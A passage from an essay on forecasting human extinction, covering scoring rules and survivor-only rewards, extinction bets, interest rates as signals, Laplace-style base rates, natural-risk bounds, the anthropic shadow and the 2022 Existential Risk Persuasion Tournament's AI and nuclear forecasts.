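A good forecast of P(K) determines K × P(K) but not the integral, which covers the harm beyond the threshold and can be far larger. Small errors in probability can also imply huge errors in the size of the harm. In the fat-tailed distributions they consider, the harm that corresponds to a given probability is proportional to that probability raised to the power −1/α, where a smaller α means a fatter tail. They put α for pandemics well below 1. If α were 0.5, a tenfold error in the probability would mean a hundredfold error in the death toll.

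This is a strong objection to using one threshold to summarise pandemic risk, but it matters much less for extinction. If we count only people alive today, the death toll can't go higher than extinction, so the integral is zero. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the integral is at most nine times K × P(K). A forecaster therefore most needs to get the probability right.

Taleb and colleagues also doubted that better probabilities help anyone decide. They asked what difference it would make to revise the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%. Tetlock and colleagues had given the more favourable example of a president who raised the estimated chance of a 2020 pandemic from 1% to 10% after intelligence briefings in autumn 2019. Both could be right, since a tenfold change is much more likely to alter a decision than a two-point one.

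Some people would modify the scores to penalise underestimates of catastrophe more heavily, because missing a real threat does more damage than a false alarm. The rule would then no longer be proper, because forecasters could improve their expected scores by misreporting their beliefs. If the Brier penalty for a missed event were ten times as large, someone who believed the risk was 1% would get the best expected score by reporting 9.2%. Anyone who knew the rule could convert the number back, but most newspaper readers would not.

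Karger and colleagues oppose penalizing forecasters more heavily for missing extinction. They think it would confuse forecasters and damage the field's credibility. They would rather have forecasters submit unbiased numbers and let policymakers decide how much caution to apply. They also predict that people who see the threats as imminent will be the most eager to overestimate them and will deny doing so on purpose. Their position is more convincing because a government can act on a 1% risk without forecasters inflating it to 9%. The heavier penalty would also have no effect in practice, since nobody would be alive to impose it after an extinction.

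### Rewards that only survivors can collect

Even a proper scoring rule fails to reward honest forecasts if forecasters receive a score only when humanity survives. Suppose a forecaster who gives a probability p of extinction receives a reward S(p) if humanity survives and nothing otherwise. If they believe the risk is p*, their expected reward is (1 − p*) × S(p). Their belief affects the size of this reward but not which p maximizes it. Someone who believes the risk is 50% therefore maximizes their expected reward by giving the same answer as someone who believes it is 1%, and under the Brier and logarithmic scores that answer is zero.

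*Human extinction by 2100* (jzima, 2017), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, closes in January 2100. A commenter recommended "the lowest possible probability" as the best strategy, because forecasters would earn points if humanity survived and nobody would care about the points if it didn't. He added that he was half joking, but *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post that quotes him, suggests that at least some forecasters take such advice seriously or are flippant about these questions for other reasons. The community forecast was 1% in October 2025. The incentive may have lowered it, but nobody knows by how much.

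Good Judgment Open avoided the problem in *Will climate change be a cause of human extinction by 2100?* (2022) by telling forecasters that it would not score their answers. This removes the reward for saying zero, but also any reward for effort. Rewarding effort is difficult on ordinary questions too. *Mantic Monday* describes an earlier Metaculus points system under which some forecasts earned points however wrong they were. Someone who spent a second on each of a thousand questions could earn more than someone who spent an hour researching one.

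Prediction markets let people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and traders often read the price as a probability. A contract that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct is worthless to anyone who holds it to the end, however high the risk, because nobody would be alive to collect. The only financial reason to buy one is to sell it later to somebody more worried. A commenter on Manifold, a play-money market, pointed out one exception. If everyone had uploaded their minds to computers, no biological humans would be left, but the winners could still collect.

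Contracts that pay on survival have the opposite problem, because they tie up money. If savings earn 4% a year, a contract that pays $1 in three years is worth at most 89 cents, even to someone certain that humanity will survive. A reader who took the price as a probability would see an 11% risk of extinction. If the contract ran to 2100, the price would be about 6 cents and the apparent risk 94%. An exchange could fix this by paying interest on the stakes, but few traders would want to wait until 2100.

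A market on Manifold, *If humanity survives this century, what beta will we retroactively assign*, is meant to reward people who judged the danger well. In 2100 a panel of experts is to estimate how likely survival had been, and traders bet on one of the numbers that describe the panel's estimate. The market could therefore pay a trader who thought the danger was severe, even though humanity survived. But the panel would have little more than hindsight for judging how close humanity had come to extinction. Karger and colleagues propose shortening the wait by scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another's answers.

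### Paying the pessimist first

Ordinary bets work for smaller disasters. The astronomer Martin Rees and the psychologist Steven Pinker could bet on a biological disaster with a million casualties because both expected the winner to be alive to collect. In a bet on human extinction, the optimist has to pay in advance because the pessimist couldn't collect after winning.

The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who expects advanced AI to destroy humanity. Caplan paid him $100 (Caplan, 2017). If AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation. The world doesn't count as ended if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". If either man dies before then, the bet passes to his heirs.

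At first sight the bet implies a probability of 50%. Yudkowsky receives $100 for certain and expects to repay $200 × (1 − p), so he gains only if p is above one half. But a dollar today can grow before 2030. If r is the yearly return he could earn after inflation, he gains when:

100 > (1 − p) × 200 / (1 + r)^13

| Yearly return after inflation | Probability of doom above which Yudkowsky gains |
|---|---|
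| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | 0% |

Even if the return were known, the bet would show only that Yudkowsky's probability was above the threshold and Caplan's was below it. Caplan described it as mainly a bet that real (after-inflation) interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

The option of borrowing makes the bet even harder to interpret. The end of the world would cancel an ordinary debt too, as the economist Scott Sumner pointed out in the comments. If Yudkowsky could borrow $100 at 4% after inflation, he would owe about $167 in 2030 instead of $200. The loan would be the better deal whatever he thought about AI, so his accepting the bet isn't necessarily evidence of his probability.

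Both men also had other reasons to bet, which the price does not show. Yudkowsky had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and Yudkowsky joked that he was using Caplan's luck to save the world. In a comment, he said that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". The stakes were small, and both men gained publicity. Caplan also had to trust that Yudkowsky, who expected the world to end, would still have $200 in 2030. Requiring Yudkowsky to set the money aside would have solved that problem, but it would have left him with less to spend before the end he expected than if he had never bet.

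*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports a second bet with the same deadline. Caplan paid Greg Colbourn $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives. Because the money doubles in less than four years, the yearly return is at least 19%. With a 2% return available elsewhere, Colbourn can expect to gain only if he puts the risk above about 46%. The bet is better evidence of his beliefs than the earlier bet is of Yudkowsky's, but he too might accept poor terms to draw attention to the danger.

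Caplan adds that people who truly expected doom would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, and that he has never met anyone who claimed to have done so. That is some evidence that their fears are weaker than they say. But someone who puts the risk at 30% also sees a 70% chance of having to repay the debt, and may not find the extra spending worth it.

### Interest rates as a forecast

If many people started borrowing and spending because they expected doom, interest rates would rise. Halperin, Mazlish and Chow (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argue that investors' expectations about AI should therefore affect real interest rates. People who think they might die soon have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer them higher rates. Expecting AI to make everyone much richer would also raise rates, because people who expect to be rich later have less reason to save now.

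Rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, so Halperin and colleagues concluded that either AI powerful enough to have these effects was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) uses the same reasoning to argue that investors did not expect such AI by 2043. Its appendix adds that the price of enjoyable goods might jump as people tried to spend their wealth before the world ended.

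A lender who thinks there is a probability h that everyone will die in the coming year needs roughly h in extra interest to make up for it. If the annual risk is constant, a 10% risk over ten years would add about one percentage point to real interest rates, a one-in-three risk over ten years about four points, and a 1% risk over five years only a fifth of a point. Inflation fears, government borrowing and expected growth can easily move rates by more than a fifth of a point. Low rates are therefore decent evidence that investors as a group don't share Turner's view, but we can't use them to distinguish a five-year risk of 1% from one of 0.01%.

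The main objection is that investors have little to gain from correcting interest rates for the risk of extinction. An investor who notices an underpriced share can buy it and profit when others notice too, but one who correctly foresees extinction can do little except spend more, and one person's spending won't move the rate. A commenter on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix by the same three economists, argues that no analyst will be paid to find out whether the risk is 1% or 10%. An investor could still profit by betting on higher rates if others became frightened well before extinction, but that requires predicting their fear as well as the danger.

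Peck reported in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (September 2026) that investors were not troubled by warnings of an AI apocalypse. They may think the danger is tiny, but investors who thought it was large might behave the same way, since no portfolio pays out after extinction.

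## Base rates for an event that has never happened

Human extinction has never happened, so dividing the number of past extinctions by any number of years gives a base rate of zero, but nobody thinks extinction is impossible. Forecasters often use an eighteenth-century statistical formula to estimate a small positive probability for events that have never happened.

### Laplace's rule of succession

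The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, given that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of a sunrise, and assumed that before seeing any we should find every value from 0% to 100% equally likely. If an event has happened s times in n trials, his rule of succession puts its probability in the next trial at:

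(s + 1) / (n + 2)

*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) compares the rule to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. For an event that has never happened, the number of successes, s, is zero, so the probability that it happens in the next trial is 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of past trials.

A five-year forecast takes a few more steps. After n quiet years, the chance that the next year is quiet too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If it is, there are now n + 1 quiet years behind us, so the chance for the following year is (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. When we multiply these fractions, nearly everything cancels, and the chance that all of the next m years are quiet is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance that the event happens within m years is therefore:

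m / (n + m + 1)

For extinction in the next five years, m is 5. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, which gives 5/200,006, or about 0.0025%. Counting from the start of the nuclear age in 1945 gives 81 years without extinction and a probability of about 6%. Counting from 2012, when deep learning (the method behind today's AI) took off, gives 14 years and a probability of 25%.

All three calculations rest on the same fact, that humanity is still here, but the highest answer is 10,000 times the lowest. Choosing a starting date means choosing a reference class. A forecaster who starts 200,000 years ago assumes that the next five years are no more dangerous than five years of the Stone Age. Starting in 2012 means ignoring everything the forecaster knows about AI except that it has not yet caused human extinction. Starting with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 would give a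 five-year risk of 50%, because the record would include only four years without extinction.

*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that the rule also implies even odds that N years without the event will be followed by at least another N + 1. Counting from 2012 therefore gives even odds of extinction by 2041.

The length of a trial also matters, though usually less. Sevilla and Erdil imagine two seismologists who have seen no earthquakes for a decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of an earthquake in the next decade at one in three. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 48%. Sevilla and Erdil propose treating time as continuous, so that after T years without an event, the chance of one in the next t years is t/(T + t). After 14 years without an event, this gives a five-year risk of 26%, compared with 25% using yearly trials.

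If the danger comes from inventions, it may be better to count inventions than years. *A toy model for technological existential risk* compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn in which most balls are harmless and a black one means extinction. Humanity has drawn no black balls, so we can apply Laplace's rule to the draws. If we have invented 1,000 technologies that count as draws and will invent ten more in the next five years, the rule gives a risk of 1%. If only ten inventions have been powerful enough to count and we will invent one more in that time, the risk is 8%. We can't determine from the historical record which inventions to include.

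### The assumption behind the rule

Laplace's prior, the belief held before looking at the evidence, gives the event a 50% chance in the first trial. Somebody who applied his rule to AI at the start of 2012 would have put the chance of extinction by 2026 at 14/15, or 93%. Hardly anyone believed that then, and it is a strange basis for a forecast now. The 25% figure comes from updating this extreme prior on 14 years without extinction.

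People make a similar mistake when they avoid calling a danger unlikely because they know little about it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines asking a friend about the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. The friend knows nothing about volcanoes and says 5%, because 1% would sound overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

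Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* notes that the rule follows from assuming ignorance and does not justify that assumption. A popular alternative, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on probabilities close to 0% or 100%. After n years without the event, it gives a probability of ½/(n + 1) for the next year, about half of what Laplace's rule gives.

Both priors give zero probability to the event never happening. Under Laplace's rule, the probability that a pattern holds forever is zero, however long it has held so far. Zabell (1989) recounts that scholars saw this as a serious setback for attempts to use probability theory to justify learning from experience. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) explains that Haldane, a British scientist, proposed a rule in 1932 that gives such a pattern a positive probability. One way to derive his formula is to start with a 50% chance that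 the event never happens and spread the other 50% evenly over all possible annual probabilities, as Laplace did. After n years without the event, the probability on Laplace's half has fallen to 1/(n + 2), so the risk is Laplace's estimate multiplied by that fraction.

| Counting from | Five-year risk under Laplace's prior | Under the Jeffreys prior | Under Haldane's prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years ago | 0.0025% | 0.0012% | 1 in 8 billion |
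| 1945 | 6% | 3% | 0.07% |
| 2012 | 25% | 14% | 1.6% |

Switching from Laplace's prior to the Jeffreys prior roughly halves the estimated risk, while Haldane's prior cuts it by a factor of 16 or more. Extinction can't be impossible, but a yearly risk of one in a billion would look the same as no risk over 14 or 81 years, and many people would say there is a decent chance that the true risk is that low.

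Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* generalises Laplace's rule so that forecasters can openly choose the chance of the event in the first trial, how quickly evidence should change that chance, when to start counting trials and what counts as one. The report is about when someone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people in every area, but the method works for any unprecedented event. A summary from Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, identifies the 50% chance in the first trial as the main problem with Laplace's rule.

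Suppose we set the chance of extinction from AI in the first year at one in a thousand and leave the rest of the rule unchanged. The five-year risk is then 0.49% if we count from 2012 and 0.46% if we count from 1945. The starting date now hardly matters, but only because neither record is long enough to change the prior much. A risk of one in a thousand a year would add up to 0.5% over five years, so the forecast is almost exactly what we assumed.

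There are reasons to assign extinction a low probability. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, notes that a catastrophe would have to kill almost everyone, across all the environments people live in, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. But this argument is about how people might die, and it doesn't depend on how many years have passed without an extinction.

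*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* criticises a related rule, which estimates how long something will last from how long it has already lasted. A new play gets its first reviews within days, and a producer will pay for a losing show only for a limited time. A forecast of when the play will close should use those time scales, not just its age. Similarly, knowledge about how soon dangerous AI might arrive is more useful than the number of years since 2012.

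### The bound on natural extinction

The 200,000-year record is much more useful for natural risks. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and many diseases threatened our ancestors as well as us, so nearly all of those years count as evidence. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this record to work out how high the total natural risk could be. That total includes hazards nobody has thought of, which adding up separate estimates for each hazard would miss.

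"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" assumes a constant yearly rate of extinction, μ, so the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). It compares humanity's probability of surviving 200,000 years at different rates with the probability at a baseline rate of one in 100 million per year, at which survival was almost certain. At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, survival would be about a million times less probable than at the baseline, so the paper rules out higher rates with near certainty. At 1 in 87,000, survival would be ten times less probable, and the paper treats this rate as a bound that probably holds. The surgeons' rule of three uses the same reasoning with different cut-offs.

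| Record of survival | Survival at the bound, compared with the baseline | Upper bound per year | Upper bound for five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (fossils from Ethiopia) | a million times less probable | 1 in 14,000 | 0.035% |
| 200,000 years | ten times less probable | 1 in 87,000 | 0.006% |
| 315,000 years (fossils from Morocco) | ten times less probable | 1 in 137,000 | 0.004% |
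| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | ten times less probable | 1 in 870,000 | 0.0006% |

The starting date matters here too, but moving it from the Ethiopian fossils to the origin of our genus changes the bound by only a factor of ten.

Other evidence fits the bounds. The highest fossil-based estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for a typical mammal species is 1.8 extinctions per million years, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Asteroids at least five kilometres across hit the Earth about once every six million years. Very large volcanic eruptions fit less easily, since by one study's estimate they occur once every 17,000 years, nearly as often as the loosest bound would allow extinctions. But communities in South Africa thrived through the worst eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago.

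The assumption of a constant rate is less secure. In *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera*, Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026) examined why older groups of marine animals survive extinction events better than younger ones. Their explanation is that vulnerable groups die out early and leave the robust ones behind, which can happen without any group becoming hardier. The same mixing effect makes a forecaster's estimate of nuclear risk fall during a long peace. It does little to weaken the bound on human extinction, which still applies to the average rate if the rate has varied.

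The bound covers only risks that have stayed the same or declined over human history. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 of the 200,000 years, and surviving the other 199,919 is no evidence of how dangerous they are. Applying the same method to the nuclear age alone, with the looser cut-off, gives an upper limit of 13% for each five-year window. For the 14 years since 2012 the limit is 56%, and hardly any forecasts people make about AI are higher than that.

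Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suspect that human-made risks are much larger than natural ones. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk in 1962 would have been at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their loosest bound on the yearly natural risk. Other risks are partly natural, such as a new disease that comes from an animal but spreads around the world by plane. Anyone who thinks such a disease has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity in a given year would have to believe that modern conditions have made disease at least 14 times as dangerous.

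### The anthropic shadow

However dangerous the past was, the people studying it must be descended from survivors, so their record cannot include their own extinction. If this makes the past look safer than it was, even the bound on natural risks may be too low. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and two colleagues made the best-known case for this bias.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) considers an eruption on the scale of Toba. Suppose such an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Of 1,000 planets like ours, 500 would have the eruption, and 50 of their populations would survive. The other 500 planets would have no eruption, and all their populations would survive. Only 50 of the 550 surviving populations, or 9%, would find an eruption in their past, although the true chance was 50%, or 5.5 times as high.

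The gap grows as the event becomes deadlier. If nobody could survive the eruption, no population would ever find one in its past. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that for events sure to extinguish humanity "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They applied this mainly to natural hazards such as impacts, eruptions and exploding stars. The bias is weaker where astronomers can use evidence from beyond Earth, such as explosions in other galaxies, because that evidence doesn't depend on anyone on Earth having survived.

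Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how far this bias could distort their bounds. They assumed that early humans had to pass some further step, such as inventing language or science, before anyone could study the record. In a model where this step happens by chance at a constant rate, the bias raises the bounds by less than a factor of two. If extinction were very common, the few populations that produced scientists would have done so early, and their records would be short. A record of 200,000 years is therefore still evidence that extinction is rare.

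The bias becomes severe only if scientists can't appear before a fixed time, for example 195,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible because the timing of human development seems to have varied a lot. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour spread through Europe and western Asia.

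The philosopher Teruji Thomas thinks no correction is necessary. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, agrees that if people knew the true chance was 50%, they should expect to find fewer eruptions in their past. But it doesn't follow that people who find few eruptions should believe the chance was 50%, because their survival is evidence too. Imagine a population that has lived through eleven periods of a million years and finds one eruption in its past. The table compares a true chance of 1 in 11 per period, which matches the record, with the 50% from the earlier example:

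| | If the true chance is 1 in 11 | If the true chance is 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives all eleven periods | 39% | 0.14% |
| There was exactly one eruption, given survival | 10% | 39% |
| Both | 3.9% | 0.054% |

The evidence favours a true chance of 1 in 11 over 1 in 2 by about 72 to 1, so the frequency in the record is a good guide. Among survivors, a record with just one eruption is about four times as probable if the true chance is 1 in 2, but surviving at all is about 280 times as probable if it is 1 in 11. Someone who considered only the first comparison would think the past had been more dangerous than the record suggests. Thomas attributes this mistake to base-rate neglect, as when a doctor interprets a test result without considering how common the disease is.

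Thomas also considers a Martian observer, who would exist whether or not anyone on Earth survived and so could have observed an extinction there. If she learned the same facts about eruptions and survival on Earth, she could treat the record like any series of coin tosses. People on Earth have essentially the same evidence, and Thomas sees no reason for them to draw a different conclusion just because they couldn't have observed their own extinction.

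Not everyone accepts this argument, which Thomas acknowledges depends on a disputed question about when people should match their beliefs to known chances. *A Pin and a Balloon* maintains that the main objections to the anthropic shadow fail, and warns that the Earth's atmosphere may have stayed habitable by luck, in which case fairly small human actions could set off runaway warming. An earlier forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, agrees with Thomas, though its author admitted to a high chance of having missed something. Thomas's argument is stronger in the eruption example, because the calculation uses both survival and the eruption record.

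The dispute over the anthropic shadow hardly matters for a five-year forecast. Even if the shadow doubled the bound on natural extinction, the five-year limit would rise only from about 0.006% to 0.012%. If the argument held in full, surviving to 2031 would also be no evidence about the risk from AI. But even on the ordinary calculation, surviving those five years would lower a person's 50% confidence in a 5.1% risk by only 1.3 percentage points.

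### Whether policymakers should use the numbers

If the years without human extinction can support estimates anywhere from 0.0025% to 25%, perhaps nobody should base policy on those estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government restricting what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that a probability alone isn't a reason. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider how a forecaster might justify such a probability.

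Insurers justify their risk estimates by counting past cases. Two sets of accident records might produce estimates of a driver's risk that differ by 20%, which is close enough for setting premiums. For extinction from AI, people have suggested reference classes such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor object that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

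A reliable theory can make up for a lack of cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to calculate how much energy would throw up enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but we could not infer from even a correct estimate whether people could control the system.

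That leaves personal judgment, and a track record on everyday questions is little help in deciding whose judgment of tiny risks to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who always knows the true probability would need about a hundred million questions to be 95% sure of outscoring a rival who is equally good but never forecasts below 1%. In one survey that titotal describes, AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

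*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, points out that critics also make forecasts. To call a risk negligible is to give it a low probability, and when Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI would increase the danger, one can ask by how much. Numbers also make it easier to see when a forecaster's opinion changes. In December 2021, the Metaculus community put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. The estimate rose to 45% by the end of January and jumped to 70% on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion, while commentators were still writing that Russia would not invade.

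The Ukraine example is less helpful for extinction by 2031, because forecasters could watch a Russian army gather at the border and had their answer within three months. Numbers also don't always make communication clearer. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who bewildered experts by calling herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%.

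Numbers help people catch mistakes, as the Metaculus post unintentionally shows. It describes someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million but would raise it to one in a thousand after a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, which they think has a 1% chance of happening. These beliefs are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack times a one-in-a-thousand risk afterwards is already one in 100,000, ten times the total they started with. The inconsistency would have been hard to notice if the person had said only that extinction was very unlikely and that an attack would worry them.

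Deciding whether to fund protection against extinction implies a judgement about how likely extinction is, even if nobody states a number. Suppose a government could spend $100 billion on a safety programme that would halve the risk of extinction over the next five years. If it counts all eight billion people alive today and values each life at $1 million, the programme is worth the money when the risk is above 0.0025%. A government that turns it down is acting as though the risk is lower than that, unless it doubts that the programme would work or has some other objection. For a slowdown of AI development that cost $10 trillion and also halved the risk, the threshold would be 0.25%.

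Both policies are worthwhile if the risk is 5.1%, only the safety programme is at 0.1%, and neither is at one in a million. A rough estimate could therefore be enough for some decisions, but the published estimates fall on both sides of each threshold, and we can't use base rates to decide which to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that when billions of lives are at stake, even a made-up probability of 1% can seem to justify drastic measures.

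Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have governments choose policies that help even if the risk from AI is negligible. This is sensible for measures that are worth having anyway, but it doesn't settle what to do about expensive ones that help only if the danger is real. They also think the burden of proof should fall on people who want to restrict others' freedom, which is a reasonable political principle but isn't evidence that the risk is low. A government that follows it until 2031 is still betting that the danger is too small, or too far off, to justify acting sooner.

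## The 2022 tournament and its forecasts for 2030

Forecasters can't work out how dangerous a new technology is from base rates, so they have to use their judgment. The largest organised collection of such judgments is from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The organisers asked participants how likely each disaster was by the end of 2030, 2050 and 2100. Participants could revise their answers until 31 October 2022, so the shortest window for extinction was a little over eight years.

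### How the tournament worked

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The experts included 32 specialists in AI, 12 in nuclear weapons, 12 in biological risks and 9 in climate change, and the other 15 studied threats to humanity in general. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the institute's research director that covers how his team recruited the experts. The team wrote to academic labs, companies and think tanks, about 500 people applied, and research assistants checked the applicants' expertise.

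Karger calls the participants a convenience sample. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists take existential risk very seriously, so this probably raised the experts' estimates. But the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the dangers to spend four months forecasting them. Three superforecasters turned Karger down because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks and preferred other pastimes. If those people had taken part, the two groups' estimates might have been even further apart.

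Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, which the organisers later merged so that the two groups could argue with each other. In the last stage, each team looked at other teams' forecasts. Participants could change their forecasts at every stage and had to explain them. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. Everyone answered the questions about extinction and catastrophe, plus a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions on subjects such as AI progress.

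The organisers set money aside to reward accurate forecasts for 2024 and 2030, using a proper scoring rule. They also paid prizes for the comments that teammates found most useful. If the 2030 extinction questions count towards the accuracy bonuses, zero is the most profitable answer, because only survivors can collect. But the incentive is tiny. Under the Brier score, an honest answer of 0.02% scores only 0.00000004 points worse than an answer of zero. Forecasters therefore had little financial reason to misreport such a small probability or to think hard about it.

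The organisers used reciprocal scoring for the 2050 and 2100 questions. Participants gave their own forecasts and earned rewards for closely predicting those of the superforecasters and the experts. Karger and his co-authors had tested the method on 1,500 members of the public, using short-run questions with answers they could check. A third of them had no incentive, a third earned money for accuracy and a third earned money for predicting superforecasters' answers. The two paid groups did about equally well, and better than the unpaid group. That is encouraging, but superforecasters are good at short-run questions, so trying to predict their answers also meant trying to predict the truth. Nobody knows whether the same is true for questions about extinction by 2100.

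### The medians and the yearly risks they imply

The organisers defined extinction as a population below 5,000. These are the median forecasts, from Hadshar's account of the AI results and the Forecasting Research Institute's account of the nuclear ones:

| Cause of extinction | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
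| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters (88) | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts (13) | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% |
| Natural causes other than disease | Superforecasters | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% |

The superforecasters thought AI was the least likely of these three causes to end humanity by 2030 and the most likely to do so by 2100.

To compare periods of different lengths, we can turn the medians into average yearly hazard rates. If the probability of extinction is P₁ by one date and P₂ by another date t years later, the average rate h between them satisfies:

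1 − h = ((1 − P₂) / (1 − P₁))^(1/t)

For the first period, P₁ is zero and t is about 8.2 years. The rates come out as follows:

| Cause and group | To the end of 2030 | 2031 to 2050 | 2051 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, superforecasters | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| AI, AI experts | 1 in 41,000 | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Nuclear, superforecasters | 1 in 820,000 | 1 in 220,000 | 1 in 78,000 |
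| Nuclear, nuclear experts | 1 in 41,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 12,000 |
| Natural, superforecasters | 1 in 2.0 million | 1 in 2.0 million | 1 in 1.7 million |

The superforecasters' yearly rate for AI is about 120 times higher in the second period than in the first, and nearly five times higher again in the third. Over five years, the first rate gives a risk of 0.00006% and the second gives 0.0075%. The one-in-a-million figure applies only to the years before 2031, so quoting it as the superforecasters' opinion of five-year extinction risk in general is a serious mistake. Spreading their 0.38% for 2100 evenly over the years is just as bad, because it gives about 0.04% by 2030, which is 400 times their forecast.

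The AI experts' rate rises 22-fold after 2030 and then falls by about 30%, so the most dangerous years in their median forecasts come before 2050, while those in the superforecasters' come later. This fits the groups' median dates for an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, which were 2046 for the experts and 2060 for the superforecasters.

The jump at the end of 2030 comes from averaging the risk over each period. Someone who expects the danger to grow smoothly would assign less risk to 2031 than to 2049.

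### Why the medians may not describe anybody

The organisers took the median for each date separately, and the person in the middle for 2030 may be nowhere near the middle for 2100. Here are three invented forecasters:

| Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2100 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00001% | 5% | 500,000-fold |
| B | 0.0001% | 0.0002% | 2-fold |
| C | 0.1% | 0.4% | 4-fold |
| Median | 0.0001% | 0.4% | 4,000-fold |

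The medians are similar to the superforecasters' real ones, but none of the three believes the danger will grow 4,000-fold. Yearly rates calculated from medians can have the same defect. In a parallel survey of college graduates, for example, the median for extinction from nuclear weapons was 1% by 2030 and also 1% by 2050. Taken literally, this means there is no risk of nuclear extinction between 2030 and 2050. Many respondents probably picked the lowest number that felt natural.

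The superforecasters' medians for natural causes imply a yearly risk of about one in two million in every period, as we should expect for asteroids and volcanoes. This is well below the limits that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from human survival. So a group's medians can be consistent across periods, at least when the participants can look up a base rate. The steep rise for AI probably reflects a real opinion that the danger was well in the future, though the factor of 120 is too fragile to rely on.

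Other medians are less consistent with each other. The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity at 0.5% by 2030, 1.83% by 2050 and 4% by 2100, so the yearly rate stays between 0.04% and 0.07%. But when their medians for nuclear extinction are divided by these numbers, the implied chance that such a catastrophe would cause extinction rises from 1 in 500 for 2030 to 1 in 54 for 2100. This is probably because people don't adjust tiny probabilities very precisely for longer periods. Growing arsenals are an unlikely reason, since the superforecasters expected only about 6% more warheads in 2040 than in 2024.

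The totals show a similar mismatch. On a separate question about extinction from any cause by 2030, the superforecasters' median was 0.01%, while their medians for AI, nuclear weapons and natural causes add up to 0.0015%. Medians for separate causes don't have to add up to the median for the total, and this list leaves out engineered diseases. But in a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction from all diseases by 2100 at 0.012%, so it is hard to see where the rest of the 2030 risk could come from.

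### The spread of answers

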